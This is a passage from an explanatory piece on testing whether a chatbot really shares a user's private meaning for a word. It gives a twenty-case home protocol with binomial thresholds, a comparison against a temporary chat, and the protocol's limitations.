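| No clear difference between the two histories | Inconclusive, unless the interval excludes a benefit of more than 5 points |
| The stranger does about as well as the model | The meaning is public in the transcript |
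| Nine or more of twenty replies picked correctly | Her chatbot's replies are recognisable, which says nothing yet about shared meaning |

Forty cases allow only a rough judgement of "about as well", for the same reason that 30 against 27 was inconclusive. The two should also choose one main comparison, preferably the pair's history against the other user's. If they made five independent comparisons and counted any *p* below 0.05 as a success, they would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

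She should also choose the setting and the opening message at this stage, so that she cannot later object that the test spoiled the connection.

### A version for one person at home

Someone without a patient friend can run a small version in an evening:

1. Write twenty short situations that you have never discussed with the chatbot, ten that fit your term and ten that don't. Write your answers on paper.
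2. Shuffle the situations and paste them into the old conversation in one message. Ask only for a yes or no to each.
3. Open an unpersonalised temporary chat, give it your one-sentence definition, and paste in the same message.
4. Count how often each chat matches your list. Then look only at the cases on which the two chats differ.

Fifteen or more matches in the old conversation would count as better than guessing, since coin flips would produce that many only 2% of the time. Thirteen or fewer would be grounds to reject a claim of 85% agreement, since a pair who agreed that often would have so few matches only about 2% of the time. Fourteen would not rule out either guessing or 85% agreement.

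The old conversation has helped more than the definition alone only if it does clearly better on the cases where the chats differ. If they differ on fewer than six cases, *p* cannot fall below 0.05. If they differ on exactly six, the old conversation has to do better on all of them to reach that level.

The main weakness is that the user writes the cases and knows the answers. If every situation that fits the term mentions silence and tenderness, both the chatbot and the temporary chat can sort the situations by their wording. Having someone else write them would fix most of this, and is worth doing even if that person helps with nothing else. Rewording a case because the answer was disappointing doesn't help either.

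Pasting all the cases into one message lets earlier answers influence later ones, and a model may balance its answers across the list without being asked. The result of a single run also depends partly on chance, and a second run in a different order would partly show how much. The home version has no stranger or other user's history for comparison, so it cannot show whether the meaning is private to the pair or whether any long conversation would have worked as well.

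The protocol is better at exposing a weak claim than at confirming a strong one. If the chatbot gets eleven of twenty right in the old conversation, the user has good reason to doubt that they share the meaning, even if their conversations went well. If it gets eighteen there and seventeen in the temporary chat, it can apply the word, but one sentence was nearly enough to teach it how.
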